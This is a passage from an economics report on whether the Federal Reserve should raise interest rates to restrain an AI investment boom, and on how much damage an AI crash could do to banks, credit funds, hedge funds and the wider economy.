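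Svensson estimates the actual fall at no more than 0.23 points, about a fifth of what the easier test requires. He combined two earlier findings. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, calculated that holding its rate one point higher for a year lowers households' inflation-adjusted debt by about 1% after two years. The economists Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor found, in data on 14 countries from 1870 to 2008, that crises are more likely after bank lending has grown fast.

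The fall in risk reaches 0.23 points only after four and a half years, when most of the extra unemployment has gone. The break-even fall in that quarter is about 0.4 points, so the estimated fall is closer but still too small. Household debt returns to its old path within about eight years. To do so it has to grow faster than usual, and from the seventh year a crisis is slightly more likely than it would have been without leaning. Over ten years the earlier fall in risk and the later rise cancel out. In Svensson's view, a central bank cannot change the amount of inflation-adjusted debt in the long run, so leaning mostly delays the risk.

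### If a crisis is more likely or does more harm

In Svensson's formula, a higher risk of a crisis weakens the case for leaning, because the extra unemployment from leaning hurts most during a crisis. A more damaging crisis does strengthen the case. People who worry about AI debt often argue that a higher risk strengthens it too.

| Chance of being in a crisis (p) | Extra unemployment in a crisis (D) | Break-even fall in p | Multiple of Svensson's 0.23 |
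|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5 points | 1.2 points | 5 |
| 10% | 5 points | 2.0 points | 9 |
| 6% | 10 points | 0.6 points | 3 |
| 10% | 10 points | 1.0 points | 4 |

Faster debt growth also makes the risk of a crisis more sensitive to interest rates. Svensson calculates that at p = 10%, the effect would be 1.6 times as large, or about 0.37 points. The break-even fall would then be five times the estimate, a ratio similar to that in the first row.

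Svensson nevertheless writes that a more severe crisis strengthens the case against leaning. This is true of the gap between cost and benefit. When D doubles, the cost doubles and the benefit quadruples, but the benefit starts so small that the gap still widens. At p = 6%, the benefit would equal the cost only if a crisis added about 26 percentage points to unemployment, more than the Great Depression added in the United States.

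If unemployment is already about 0.3 points below the desired level because interest rates are too low, the first small rate rise does no harm. The Federal Reserve may have been in that position in 2026, but a rise that only offsets inflation is not leaning, so Svensson's objection does not apply to it.

### How certain are the estimates?

In 2016 the economists Tobias Adrian and Nellie Liang argued that reasonable changes to Svensson's assumptions would reverse the result. Raising interest rates by one point might cut the chance of a crisis by a point, or make a crisis half a point milder. Svensson answered in *How Robust Is the Result...* (2017) that the evidence was far from supporting either figure. For leaning to break even, debt's effect on the chance of a crisis would have to be 13 standard errors larger than Schularick and Taylor's estimate. A standard error measures how far an estimate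 is likely to be off by chance, and being off by even three is rare. Household debt's effect on the severity of a crisis would have to be 40 standard errors larger than Svensson's preferred estimate.

These numbers are less decisive than they seem, because each describes only one of the two findings that Svensson combined. The other finding, that higher rates reduce debt, is much weaker. The Riksbank's estimate of this effect is not statistically different from zero, so the effect could have either sign. Some studies find that a rate rise increases debt relative to GDP, because it slows income growth faster than people repay their loans. This uncertainty makes both a large benefit and a negative benefit from leaning more plausible than the figure of 13 standard errors implies.

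International Monetary Fund staff reviewed the evidence in 2015. Their central estimate was that raising interest rates by one percentage point for a year cuts the chance of a crisis by 0.02 points a quarter, but the largest estimate they found was 0.3. If that larger effect lasted two years, it would lower the chance of being in a crisis by about 2.4 points, enough to pass the test above. The staff still judged that the costs would probably exceed the benefits. Given this evidence, a policymaker who guards against the worst case might lean noticeably, while one who uses the central estimate would hardly lean at all.

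The data also fit AI poorly. The Riksbank studied household debt, and Schularick and Taylor studied bank loans to households and companies. Neither study covers loans from private credit funds to data-centre developers. Such loans may respond more to interest rates than mortgages do, but nobody has yet measured the difference, or how these loans affect the chance of a crisis.

### Crises that leave lasting losses

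Svensson assumes that a crisis raises unemployment for two years and then ends. Gourio, Kashyap and Sim (2017) offer the strongest challenge to that assumption in *The Tradeoffs in Leaning Against the Wind*, where they suppose that a crisis permanently lowers output by 10%. They point out that in 2016 American output was still about 13% below its path before the 2008 crisis and showed no sign of catching up. Some economists blame part of that shortfall on a productivity slowdown that began before the crisis.

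By the usual rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of unemployment lowers output by about 2%. Svensson's crisis therefore lowers output by 10% for two years, a total loss of a fifth of one year's output. A permanent 10% loss, discounted at 4% a year, equals two and a half years' output, more than twelve times as much.

Unlike a larger D, a permanent loss of economic capacity adds to the benefit of preventing a crisis without adding to the harm from leaning. Unemployment can return to normal while people remain poorer, and earlier leaning does not make that loss worse. With the other numbers unchanged, a crisis would have to do about five times as much harm as Svensson assumes for leaning to break even. This comparison is rough because it sets squared unemployment beside lost output, but it explains how Gourio and colleagues can favour leaning while agreeing that interest rates have little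 effect on the risk of a crisis.

In the model of Gourio and colleagues, leaning helps only if companies sometimes borrow too much for reasons other than changes in productivity and demand. Otherwise, keeping inflation steady is enough. The model represents those other reasons as changes in the tax advantage of debt, and Congress made such a change in its tax law of July 2025. If crises in the model are much smaller, leaning does more harm than good. The argument therefore supports leaning against a boom that could end like the one before 2008, but not against one that would end like the boom in technology shares in 2000.

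Svensson has tested longer crises and found that they strengthen the case against leaning, but those tests assume a longer period of high unemployment with no permanent losses. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Cost-benefit Analysis of Leaning against the Wind* (2019) lists the possibility that crises permanently damage productivity among the most serious criticisms of Svensson's method.

### Leaning all the time

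Economists at the Bank for International Settlements have a different objection to Svensson, who studies a central bank that raises its rate for a year and then brings it back. They say a central bank should take account of debt at all times, keeping rates a little higher in booms and lower in slumps. They argued in 2016 that if it waits until the danger is plain, it will inevitably end up "doing too little too late".

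Andrew Filardo and Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul modelled an economy with repeated financial booms and busts. The best policy in their model leans harder as debt builds up and eases off as a crisis approaches. It lowers the chance of a crisis and makes the booms and busts milder.

Svensson replies that the 2016 paper examined both a single rate rise and the best policy over ten years, and that the best policy was to keep rates very slightly lower than usual. Svensson thinks Filardo and Rungcharoenkitkul get a different answer because they assume a crisis does the same damage whether the economy is strong or weak, which leaves out the largest cost of leaning.

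Existing data cannot show whether steady leaning makes lenders more cautious. Advocates expect it to, once lenders know that the central bank will respond to every boom, but few central banks have ever followed such a rule. A central bank that adopted the rule in 2026 would also have to start in the middle of a boom, after lenders had already made many of their loans expecting it not to lean.

### Rate rises in past booms

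The most direct evidence comes from central banks that raised interest rates during a boom. It is hard to interpret because central banks usually raise rates when the economy is running hot, and crises often follow hot economies anyway. *Leaning against the Wind and Crisis Risk* (Schularick, ter Steege and Ward, 2021) avoids this problem by studying countries that fixed their exchange rate to another country's currency. Such a country has to follow the other country's interest rate, whatever the state of its own economy. In December 1991, for example, Germany raised rates to contain inflation after reunification, and Sweden had to follow during its own credit and property boom.

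Schularick and colleagues used data on 17 rich countries since 1870. They found 171 credit booms in countries with fixed exchange rates, and in 98 of them the country was exposed to a rise in the foreign interest rate. They used only the part of each change in the foreign rate that earlier economic data did not predict. In their data, a crisis means trouble at banks, such as runs, defaults, forced mergers or large public rescues.

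In a credit boom, a one-point rise in interest rates roughly doubled the risk of a crisis, from 4.8% a year to around 10%. When fast credit growth coincided with rising share or house prices, it added six to eight points to the risk for up to two years. The estimates suggested a later fall in risk in only a few cases. One was in the fourth year, when credit and shares had boomed together, but that fall was too small to offset the earlier increase.

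The break-even test compares the cost of leaning with how much it lowers the chance of a crisis, but in these results leaning raised that chance. Both studies can be right, because Svensson counts only the slow effect of rates on debt. A rate rise also increases borrowers' interest bills at once and lowers the value of the assets behind their loans, which can bankrupt borrowers long before slower lending makes the system safer.

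Raising rates in the first year of a boom in credit and shares neither set off crises nor prevented them. Leaning did not make the eventual crisis milder either, as output fell about 8% below trend whether or not rates had risen beforehand. This also counts against Mishkin's claim, in Central Banking's *Tackling asset-price bubbles*, that raising rates often makes a bubble burst more severely.

The study's main weakness is that countries with fixed exchange rates have less freedom than the United States. They cannot choose when to raise rates, and they cannot cut them when banks get into trouble without risking their currencies. Both limits may make crises more likely after a rise. Schularick and colleagues also say that the study covers only surprise rises, so it does not test the steady leaning that the Bank for International Settlements recommends. But they add that a move to steady leaning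 would look like a series of surprises until investors believed in it.

### What happens to share prices

Donald Kohn, then vice chair of the Fed, conceded in November 2008 that cleaning up after the housing bubble had proved much harder than expected, but he still doubted that modest rate rises would "reliably and materially damp speculation". Some economists argue that higher rates can even make a bubble in shares larger.

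The argument assumes that a bubble must grow at least as fast as money in a safe investment, which is the condition behind the test for explosive prices. When interest rates rise, the bubble therefore has to grow faster, while the fundamental value falls. *The Effects of Monetary Policy on Stock Market Bubbles* (Galí and Gambetti, 2015) gives an example in which half of the share price is a bubble, and interest rates rise by one percentage point and then drift back by a fifth of the remaining gap each period. The price falls by 2.4% at first, then recovers and ends 2.5% above where it began.

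The effect of a rate rise on the share price depends on how investors react on the day. The theory allows for the rise to frighten them. If it shrinks the bubble by 8% at once, the share price falls by 6.4% and ends 1.5% below its starting level. We therefore need data to find out how investors react.

Galí and Gambetti used quarterly American figures from 1960 to 2011 on output, prices, dividends, interest rates and the S&P 500, and let the relationships between them change over time. Until the late 1970s, an unexpected rate rise lowered share prices for a long time, as most people would expect. From the early 1980s, share prices fell at first after such a rise and then climbed above their old level. This effect was strongest in the 1980s and 1990s, including the years before the crashes of 1987 and 2000.

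The result depends on assuming that the Fed does not react to share prices within the same quarter. When Galí and Gambetti assumed instead that a 10% rise in shares leads the Fed to raise its rate by about 0.2 points, the finding reversed, and rate rises lowered share prices by more than they lowered fundamental value. They prefer the first assumption because the evidence for such a reaction comes largely from the Fed's response to the 1987 crash. The result is too sensitive to this assumption to show that leaning inflates bubbles, but it does weaken the case of those who take for granted that leaning deflates them.

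### Three cases

Economists disagree about what the three most famous cases of raising rates in a boom show.

The Fed's interest rate rises of 1928 and 1929 are the standard warning against leaning. According to Schularick and colleagues, most economic historians think the rises played an important part in setting off the Great Depression. Advocates of leaning answer that the Fed had fuelled the boom by cutting its rate in 1927, partly to help Britain keep its gold. The rises also did not stop speculation quickly, and the Dow Jones index of leading shares nearly doubled between the start of 1928 and September 1929. As interest rates on loans to stockbrokers climbed, companies and other non-bank lenders rushed to lend to them. Private credit funds could respond to high rates on AI loans in the same way.

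The Bank of Japan raised its main rate from 2.5% in May 1989 to 6% in August 1990. The Nikkei share index peaked at the end of 1989 and lost almost half its value in nine months. Land prices began to fall in 1991, and years of weak growth followed. Opponents of leaning say the Bank burst a bubble and could not repair the damage. Bernanke and Gertler put much of the blame on the Bank keeping rates too high for too long after the crash. Those who favour leaning blame it for keeping its rate at 2.5% for more than two years while shares and land soared and consumer prices barely rose. The finance ministry also restricted property lending in the spring of 1990, so nobody can say how much of the fall in share and land prices came from interest rates.

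Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, raised its rate from 0.25% in mid-2010 to 2% a year later, partly out of concern about household debt. Its own forecasts showed inflation below target and unemployment above its sustainable level, according to Svensson (2016), in *Should monetary policy ever lean against the wind?* Svensson sat on the Riksbank's board at the time and opposed the policy. No crash followed, but inflation fell to about zero, and by October 2014 the Riksbank had cut its rate to zero.

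Defenders of the Riksbank note that the economy grew by about 6% in 2010 and that the euro crisis also held down inflation in the following years. Sweden had no financial crisis, but this is weak evidence that the policy worked. On Svensson's estimates, the interest rate rise of 1.75 points would have lowered the chance of a crisis by at most 0.4 points, and Sweden had a better than 90% chance of avoiding one in any case. Household debt remained at about 170% of income.

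### Who would pay for leaning against AI

Raising interest rates works best on assets that take a long time to pay for themselves, and AI chips do not take long. Suppose a buyer borrows $100 and repays it in equal yearly amounts over the life of the asset.

| Asset | Years to repay | Yearly payment at 7% | Yearly payment at 8% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 5 | $24.39 | $25.05 | 2.7% |
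| Data-centre building | 15 | $10.98 | $11.68 | 6.4% |
| House | 30 | $8.06 | $8.88 | 10.2% |

An extra percentage point on interest rates raises the cost of a house by almost four times as large a percentage as it raises the cost of chips, whoever the buyer is. Raising rates therefore becomes a poorer way to restrain AI investment as more of that investment goes to short-lived equipment.

The hyperscalers' size also protects them from higher interest rates. If the seven largest AI firms had to pay one percentage point more on all $800 billion of their recorded debt, it would cost them $8 billion a year. Four of them plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. Much of the debt also has a fixed rate, so the actual increase would be smaller. An increase of that size will not stop a company that believes it must build or lose its market.

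Smaller firms are much more exposed to higher interest rates. For the owner of the $100 million data centre with an $80 million floating-rate loan, a one-point rise takes more than a fifth of the money left after interest. AI developers that still lose money are exposed through their share price. If investors want a return of 9% a year and expect income to grow by 7% a year, a share is worth 50 times next year's income. If they want 9.25% instead, it is worth about 44 times, a fall of 11%. A company that pays its bills by selling shares, as OpenAI partly does, would then have to sell a larger stake to raise the same money.

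The failure of firms like these could still hurt the giants. If a tenant in Ohio went bankrupt, Nvidia would have to pay out on its guarantee. Evidence from past booms suggests that an interest-rate rise meant to make a crash less likely could start one, and this is one way it could happen.

Most of the people who would pay for higher interest rates have nothing to do with AI. House buyers face the largest increase in the table. Small companies borrow mainly from banks, often at rates that move with the Fed's, and cannot sell bonds to the public as Meta can. The American government owes investors more than $30 trillion and has to refinance about a third of it within a year. If a one-point rate increase lasted and reached the rates on that debt, taxpayers would pay about $100 billion a year more after twelve months, over ten times the extra bill for the seven AI firms.

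Leaning would also put people out of work. The modest leaning that Wadhwani favours might mean raising interest rates by a quarter of a point. On Svensson's figures, doing that for a year would raise unemployment by about 0.12 percentage points at its peak, or roughly 200,000 American workers. In return, the chance of being in a crisis would fall by at most 0.06 percentage points. These figures come from Swedish estimates and may be far off for the United States, but the benefit would have to be about five times larger to justify the added unemployment.

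### Inflation and fragility together

The Fed raised rates in September 2026, while many AI firms were heavily in debt, to bring down inflation. The evidence from past booms applies only partly, because it concerns rate rises that earlier economic data did not predict. Investors could see this one coming, because inflation was well above target.

*Artificial Intelligence and Monetary Policy* (Lenzu, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, describes how AI itself could cause this predicament. Companies that adopt AI may become less efficient at first, while they reorganise and train staff, and so raise their prices. Meanwhile, investors bid up AI assets in the hope of later gains. The economy then has rising costs and fragile finances at once. Lenzu calls this combination an AI-specific risk of stagflation and considers the interest rate alone "ill-suited to address" it. Raising rates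 would slow inflation but could make weak borrowers default, and cutting rates would support those borrowers but add to inflation and the boom.

The argument is theoretical, and so far most of the inflation of 2026 has come from tariffs and energy rather than from companies struggling to use AI. But the dilemma is the same whatever the source of the inflation. The dilemma also affects Svensson's calculation, where D is the extra unemployment that remains after the central bank cuts rates in a crisis. If inflation prevents those cuts, D is larger and the test for leaning is easier to pass. But higher rates would also raise unemployment before the crisis.

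Lenzu thinks central banks should keep their current goals but look more closely at companies' costs and choose policies that work reasonably well even if officials have misjudged how AI is changing the economy. Using macroprudential policy as a second tool would relieve the conflict more directly. *Leaning Against the Wind*, a paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, compares tools by their effects on the whole range of likely growth and inflation, including the worst outcomes. It finds that when finance is loose, tightening macroprudential policy brings a net gain, while raising interest rates brings a net loss.

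American officials may find that second tool hard to use. Gourio and colleagues describe an exercise in which four presidents of regional Federal Reserve Banks responded to an imaginary boom in commercial property, financed mainly by small banks and capital markets. The presidents found many of the regulatory tools too slow or too narrow. They preferred stress tests, guidance from supervisors and larger margins on short-term loans secured by bonds. Interest rates "came more quickly to the fore" than the organisers had expected. Inflation in the exercise was close to its target, so the presidents could consider using rates against the boom without making another problem worse.

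## How much damage would an AI crash do, and could it be repaired?

Restraining a boom is worthwhile only if the crash it might prevent would do serious harm, and some crashes do far more harm than others. American technology shares lost more than three-quarters of their value after March 2000, but the recession that followed was one of the mildest on record. Losses on American mortgages, which began in 2007, were smaller at first but led to the worst slump since the 1930s, and debt explains most of the difference.

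### Shares, houses and credit

The best-known comparison is "Leveraged Bubbles", a 2015 study of recessions in 17 rich countries since 1870. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2016) summarise it for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences*. They count a bubble when share or house prices rose unusually fast and later fell by at least 15%. They sort recessions by whether a bubble came first and whether credit had grown faster or slower than average. They leave out everything from 2007 onwards, so the Great Recession cannot affect the results.

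| Type of recession | Output per person after one year | Output per person after five years |
|---|---|---|
| No bubble, average credit growth | Down about 1% | Up about 7% |
| Share bubble | Down about 2% | Up about 4% |
| Housing bubble with fast credit growth | Deeper fall than in a normal recession | Still below the starting level |

Five years after a stock market bubble, people are about 3% poorer than they would be after an ordinary recession. In the American economy, which produces about $32 trillion a year, that is roughly $900 billion a year. After a credit-fuelled housing bubble, the gap is at least 6.5%, or more than $2 trillion a year. Housing bubbles were rare, but more than half of them ended in a financial crisis.

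Most people buy shares with savings and houses with borrowed money. When house prices fall, some owners have to sell or cut their spending to repay their loans, which lowers prices further. The AI boom has features of both a share bubble and a housing bubble, because savers and pension funds own most of the shares, while developers borrow much of the cost of the data centres.

The three economists have given different answers on whether credit makes a share crash worse. In a 2015 World Economic Forum column, *What are the economic costs of asset price bubbles?*, they wrote that share bubbles clearly do more damage when credit has grown faster than average, whichever years they examine. Their 2016 summary of the same study reports no statistically significant difference. They still treat share bubbles as much less dangerous than leveraged housing bubbles. They also warn that share crashes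 may not cause the damage that follows them, since prices may fall because investors see a recession coming.

### After 2000 and after 2007

In a 2012 speech, Bernanke noted that the dotcom crash had destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth without causing a financial crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 financial crisis, put the loss of household wealth in that crisis at nearly $11 trillion.

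| | After March 2000 | After mid-2007 |
|---|---|---|
| First to lose money | Shareholders and owners of telecom bonds | Homeowners, and the banks and funds that had borrowed to hold mortgages |
| American bank failures | 18 in 2001–03 | 465 in 2008–12 |
| Fall in American output, peak to trough | Less than 1% | About 4% |
| American unemployment | Rose from 3.9% to 6.3% | Rose from 4.4% to 10% |
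| Fed's main interest rate | Cut from 6.5% to 1% | Cut from 5.25% to almost zero |

The Fed cut its rate by more than five points after both 2000 and 2007, so the size of the cuts does not explain why the second slump was so much worse. After 2000, banks were healthy enough to pass on lower rates, and households with falling share portfolios could still borrow against their homes. Cheap mortgages encouraged house building, which replaced some of the lost business investment and contributed to the next boom. After 2007, many households owed more than their homes were worth and banks were short of capital, so the cuts reached fewer borrowers.

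Risky "subprime" mortgages came to only about $1.3 trillion in 2007, not much more than the $1.1 trillion of public AI debt that the Fed counted in October 2026. In March 2007, Fed chair Ben Bernanke thought the trouble would probably be contained. But investment banks and off-balance-sheet vehicles had bought mortgage securities with loans they had to repay within days or months. An investment bank with $30 of assets for each $1 of its own capital fails if those assets lose 4%. Lenders could not tell which borrowers held the bad mortgages, so they pulled their money from sound borrowers too.

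Official estimates of the losses grew as this happened. In April 2008 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated potential losses of about $945 billion. A year later it estimated $2.7 trillion for assets that originated in the United States.

On its own, the amount of AI debt is therefore a poor guide to the danger. It may matter less than how soon lenders can demand their money back and whether they can see who is bearing the losses.

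### Lower spending and cancelled building

An AI crash would probably begin with share prices, because investors can sell shares in seconds. By Bernanke and Gertler's figure, households spend about four cents more for each extra dollar of share wealth, so a $10 trillion loss would cut American spending by $400 billion a year, or about 1.25% of output. The full drop would take a year or two, and most of it would come from richer households, who own most of the shares.

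Gita Gopinath, who had recently left the second-highest post at the IMF, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dotcom one would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. It would also cut growth in American consumption by 3.5 percentage points and growth in output by about two points, not counting any fall in investment. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, with somewhat tighter borrowing conditions, would take 0.4 points off world growth. The estimates differ mainly because Gopinath assumed a larger fall in prices, and neither includes a wave of defaults on data-centre loans.

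After a crash, companies would also cancel building projects. The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend $740 billion in 2026, equal to about 2.3% of American output. If they halved that spending, and half of the $370 billion cut would have gone on imported equipment, American output would fall by about 0.6%. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would lose much of the spending on imports. Long-term purchase contracts would slow the cuts. Investment could also fall outside AI. American business investment as a whole fell by about 9% between 2000 and 2002, although the excess had been largely in technology and telecoms.

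Adding the two effects gives a rough size for a crash without a credit crisis.

| | Share wealth falls by $10 trillion | Share wealth falls by $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Lower household spending | 1.25% of output | 2.5% of output |
| Hyperscalers halve their investment | 0.6% of output | 0.6% of output |
| Total | About 1.9% of output | About 3.1% of output |
| Rise in unemployment | About 0.9 points | About 1.6 points |

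The last row uses the rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of unemployment goes with about 2% less output. The estimate leaves out the rate cuts that would reduce the damage and the further spending cuts by people who lose their jobs. It suggests a recession roughly like the one that followed the dotcom crash, when unemployment rose by 2.4 percentage points. For an AI crash to resemble 2008, lenders would also have to get into financial trouble.

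### Defaults and guarantees

The first borrowers to default would probably be cloud start-ups and data-centre developers whose customers depend on investors' money. When an AI company can no longer sell shares, it stops paying for computing, and the data centre's owner loses the rent that was meant to repay the loan.

The lender's loss depends on how the length of the loan compares with the life of the equipment. Suppose a site costs $100 million, of which $60 million is chips, and the owner borrows $80 million at 8%, repaid in equal yearly payments over 15 years. After five years the owner still owes about $63 million. If the tenant leaves then, the chips are worthless and the building sells for $35 million, the lender is about $28 million short. Repayment over five years would have prevented the loss, but the yearly payment would have been about $20 million instead of $9 million, and few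 owners could have afforded it.

According to EconoTimes, Barr pointed out in his November speech that guarantees from large companies would shift some of these losses from lenders to the guarantors.

A guarantee on the resale value of chips is especially risky because each default makes the next payout larger. Suppose a chipmaker has promised lenders that 100,000 chips will resell for at least $15,000 each. If the resale price falls to $12,000, it owes them $300 million. If the lenders then sell the chips they have seized and drive the price down to $9,000, the total rises to $600 million, and the cheap second-hand chips compete with the chipmaker's new ones. The chipmaker could limit the damage by buying up the old chips itself, but it would need cash just as orders were drying up.

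The hyperscalers could meet large payments from their profits. This is an important difference from 2008, when many of the firms that had guaranteed mortgage securities had little capital to cover their guarantees. But the hyperscalers would probably free up the money by building less. In the table above they halve their investment, and heavy payouts on guarantees could push them to cut more.

### Private credit funds, insurers and banks

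Private credit funds would bear much of the loss on the riskier loans. Many limit how much investors can withdraw, which prevents a sudden run. But a fund that has to save cash for departing investors makes fewer new loans, including to medium-sized companies that have nothing to do with AI. The Fed's November report finds this already happening on a small scale, according to Fan's summary. Funds are restricting withdrawals, more money is leaving them than entering, and shares have fallen in business development companies, listed funds that lend to smaller firms.

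Life insurers rarely have to sell assets quickly, but the Fed found that the largest of them are as heavily leveraged as they have ever been, so moderate losses would use up much of their capital. Insurers that want to rebuild their capital buy fewer corporate bonds, which raises borrowing costs for every company that issues them.

The largest American banks' exposure of close to $1 trillion covers large technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose companies, private credit vehicles and the utilities that supply the power, according to EconoTimes. The total counts a loan to Microsoft the same way as a loan to a developer with one financially weak tenant. If a fifth of the total were owed by weak borrowers, half of that debt defaulted and the banks recovered half of the defaulted amount, they would lose $50 billion. Barr said that a 6% cut in the largest banks' required capital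 came to $60 billion, which implies a requirement of roughly $1 trillion. The loss would equal about 5% of that.

The Fed's 2025 stress test assumed that unemployment reached 10% and share prices halved. It found that 22 large banks would together lose about $550 billion and still have more than the minimum required capital. The test was not about AI, but its assumptions were harsher than any of the AI estimates above.

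A rise in long-term interest rates could add to the banks' losses. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, a chapter of its spring report, explains that higher rates lower the market value of fixed-rate assets and can lead their owners to lend less. Fan notes that the banks still have large losses of this kind. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after it sold bonds that had lost value and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. An AI crash would normally lower long-term rates as investors moved to government bonds, and the banks' bonds would recover. The banks would be in more danger if those rates rose during a crash instead.

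### Forced selling by hedge funds

Hedge funds could cause such a rise. Fan reports that their leverage is the highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, and that a small number of funds account for most of it. They use the borrowed money to trade shares, interest-rate contracts and US government bonds. A fund that loses money on AI shares and must repay its lenders will sell whatever it can sell fastest, often government bonds.

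Trades in government bonds earn tiny profits relative to their size, so funds borrow almost all the money for them. A fund might hold $1 billion of bonds with $20 million of its own money and $980 million of loans that it renews every day. If nervous lenders raise the share that the fund must put up itself from 2% to 4%, its $20 million supports only $500 million of bonds, and it has to sell half its holding even if bond prices have not moved. In March 2020, when the pandemic led investors to sell almost everything, hedge funds' bond sales helped to disrupt the market, and the Fed bought more than $1 trillion of government bonds in about a month to steady it.

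The banks that lend to the funds could lose money too. In a 2024 exercise, the Fed estimated that the biggest American banks would lose between $70 billion and $85 billion if five large hedge funds failed at once. That is more than the $50 billion in the illustration above, so banks could lose more on hedge funds than on data centres.

Automated trading may speed up the selling. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports Barr's fear that traders who rely on AI models could behave like a herd and disrupt markets. Nobody has yet seen this happen on a large scale, and similar programs may also buy when prices fall too far. Forced selling could cause damage within days, while losses on leases and loans would take years to appear.

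### What officials expect

The European Central Bank's November review compares AI finance with the boom before 2008, and Lichtenberg lists the similarities the review identifies. The comparison is most worrying where lenders could withdraw their money quickly, and least worrying where a company with large profits backs the debt.

| Resemblance on the ECB's list | What happened in 2007–08 | How far AI is similar |
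|---|---|---|
| Debt-like promises off the books | Vehicles lost their short-term funding within months, and banks took the assets back | Leases run for years, so the debt would return to the books slowly |
| Revenue that loops back to its source | No close equivalent, although investors also lacked clear information | Reported demand would fall when suppliers stopped investing |
| Credit ratings that markets may doubt | Agencies cut many top-rated mortgage securities to junk | Investors want more interest on hyperscalers' bonds, but the companies remain very profitable |
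| Loans that outlast what they paid for | Houses lasted, but their prices did not | Chips may be obsolete before the owners repay |
| Leverage outside the banks | Investment banks and vehicles failed or needed rescue | Hedge funds are highly leveraged, private credit funds much less so |

The ECB expects the big technology companies' leverage to rise and their credit ratings to fall if the debt returns to their books. That would hurt shareholders and bondholders, but lenders would have time to adjust if the debt returned slowly.

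In Milan on 16 November, Barr, like the ECB, was less concerned about direct losses, because the debt behind the boom is still limited and the largest banks have plenty of capital. He worried more that hedge funds might have to sell quickly after a sharp reversal, and he wanted banks to keep watching their exposure to trading partners with large AI positions. He was also concerned that the deals are opaque. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that if sentiment turned, "it is hard to know where risk resides".

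Barr's point that debt is limited is less reassuring than the capital banks hold. Subprime debt was limited too, and AI debt is growing quickly. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026) puts expected AI-linked borrowing in 2026 above $800 billion. Capital protects banks whatever the source of the loss, but Barr objects that the Fed is now reducing the amount they must hold. Michelle Bowman, who has led that reduction, shares much of his concern about AI. She said on 10 November that disappointing returns could trigger a large fall in share prices, and that complex financing makes it harder to judge whether a trading partner is safe.

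Hedgeweek's *Bessent dismisses systemic AI risks at private hedge fund investor gathering* (2026) reports that in October the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, a former hedge fund manager, rejected the idea that the investment boom threatens the financial system. His opinion matters in practice because the Fed needs the Treasury's approval for emergency lending programmes.

People in finance have become much more worried about AI. In the New York Fed's autumn survey, 87% of contacts named it as a worrying shock, up from 50% in the spring. A broad fall in the price of risky assets came next, at 52%. But the contacts expected the most severe consequences from cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt, according to Fan. The survey therefore offers little evidence that they expect another crisis like 2008.

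### Would rate cuts work?

Repairing the damage from a crash requires both emergency lending and interest rate cuts, and high inflation limits the cuts much more than the lending.

The Fed can lend to banks in an emergency without cutting interest rates, as it did in March 2023. Within a week of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the Fed's emergency lending to banks had risen by about $300 billion, and a few days later it raised rates by a quarter of a point because inflation was still too high. It could lend this way after an AI crash to help a bank or calm the market for government bonds. Such loans would do little for a data center developer whose tenant had gone bankrupt, because the developer would have lost its income for good.

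The Fed would have less room to cut rates than in the past. Its rate is a little under 4%, and it cut by more than five points after both earlier crashes. If the economy needed a cut of five and a half points and got four, unemployment would be about 0.75 points higher than with the full cut, on Svensson's figures, and about 1.3 million more Americans would be out of work. A further rise in December would give the Fed another quarter of a point to cut, but it would also put more strain on weak borrowers.

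Inflation could force the Fed to stop cutting interest rates well before they reached zero. Taylor's rule, described earlier in the report, gives a rough idea of where the cuts would stop if a recession left output 5% below what the economy can sustain and the normal real rate were 1%.

| Inflation after the crash | Interest rate the rule gives | Cut from 3.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.6 points |
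| 2% | 0.5% | 3.4 points |
| 1% | −1% | 3.9 points, then the rate hits zero |

The outcome of an AI crash depends on what it does to consumer prices. On 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman Brothers failed, the Fed left its interest rate at 2%. Consumer prices had risen by 5.4% in a year, largely because of oil, and this high inflation delayed the Fed's response by a few weeks. The slump then cut demand for oil so sharply that by December annual inflation was close to zero, and the Fed had cut its rate to almost nothing.

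In the 1970s, inflation delayed the Fed's response much longer. American shares lost almost half their value between January 1973 and October 1974, but an oil embargo was raising prices at the same time. The Fed raised its interest rate to about 13% in the middle of 1974, while the economy was already shrinking, and unemployment reached 9% in May 1975.

An AI crash in late 2026 could resemble either example. It would lower the price of chips, components and electricity, which data centres have helped to push up, and weaker demand would hold down other prices. It would not remove tariffs, and it would ease the energy shortage only as far as people and companies used less energy. On balance, the Fed would probably be able to cut interest rates, but later and by less than investors are used to. In its review, the ECB expects the factors that have cushioned the energy shock, such as sales from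 strategic oil reserves, to fade, which would delay cuts further.

### Can governments still afford to help?

When rate cuts are not enough, governments can cut taxes or spend more. U.S. federal debt held by investors was about a third of annual output before both earlier crashes. It doubled to about 70% by 2012, as tax revenue fell sharply and Congress spent money on banks, benefits and public works. It is now about 100%.

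A similar rise would take government debt to about 135% of output. At an average interest rate of 4%, the interest would cost 5.4% of output a year, compared with about 1.4% in 2012. The government could still respond, since the United States borrows in its own currency and investors usually buy its bonds in a crisis. But it would have to cover the extra interest every year afterwards through higher taxes, lower spending or more borrowing.

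Investors may be less willing to lend to governments next time. The ECB finds that higher inflation and worries about public finances have already pushed up long-term bond yields considerably, and that borrowing to trade government bonds is becoming more common. Britain briefly faced this problem in September 2022, when the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Long-term yields rose by more than a percentage point in a few days. Pension funds with leveraged bond holdings had to sell, and the Bank of England bought bonds even though it was raising interest rates to fight inflation.

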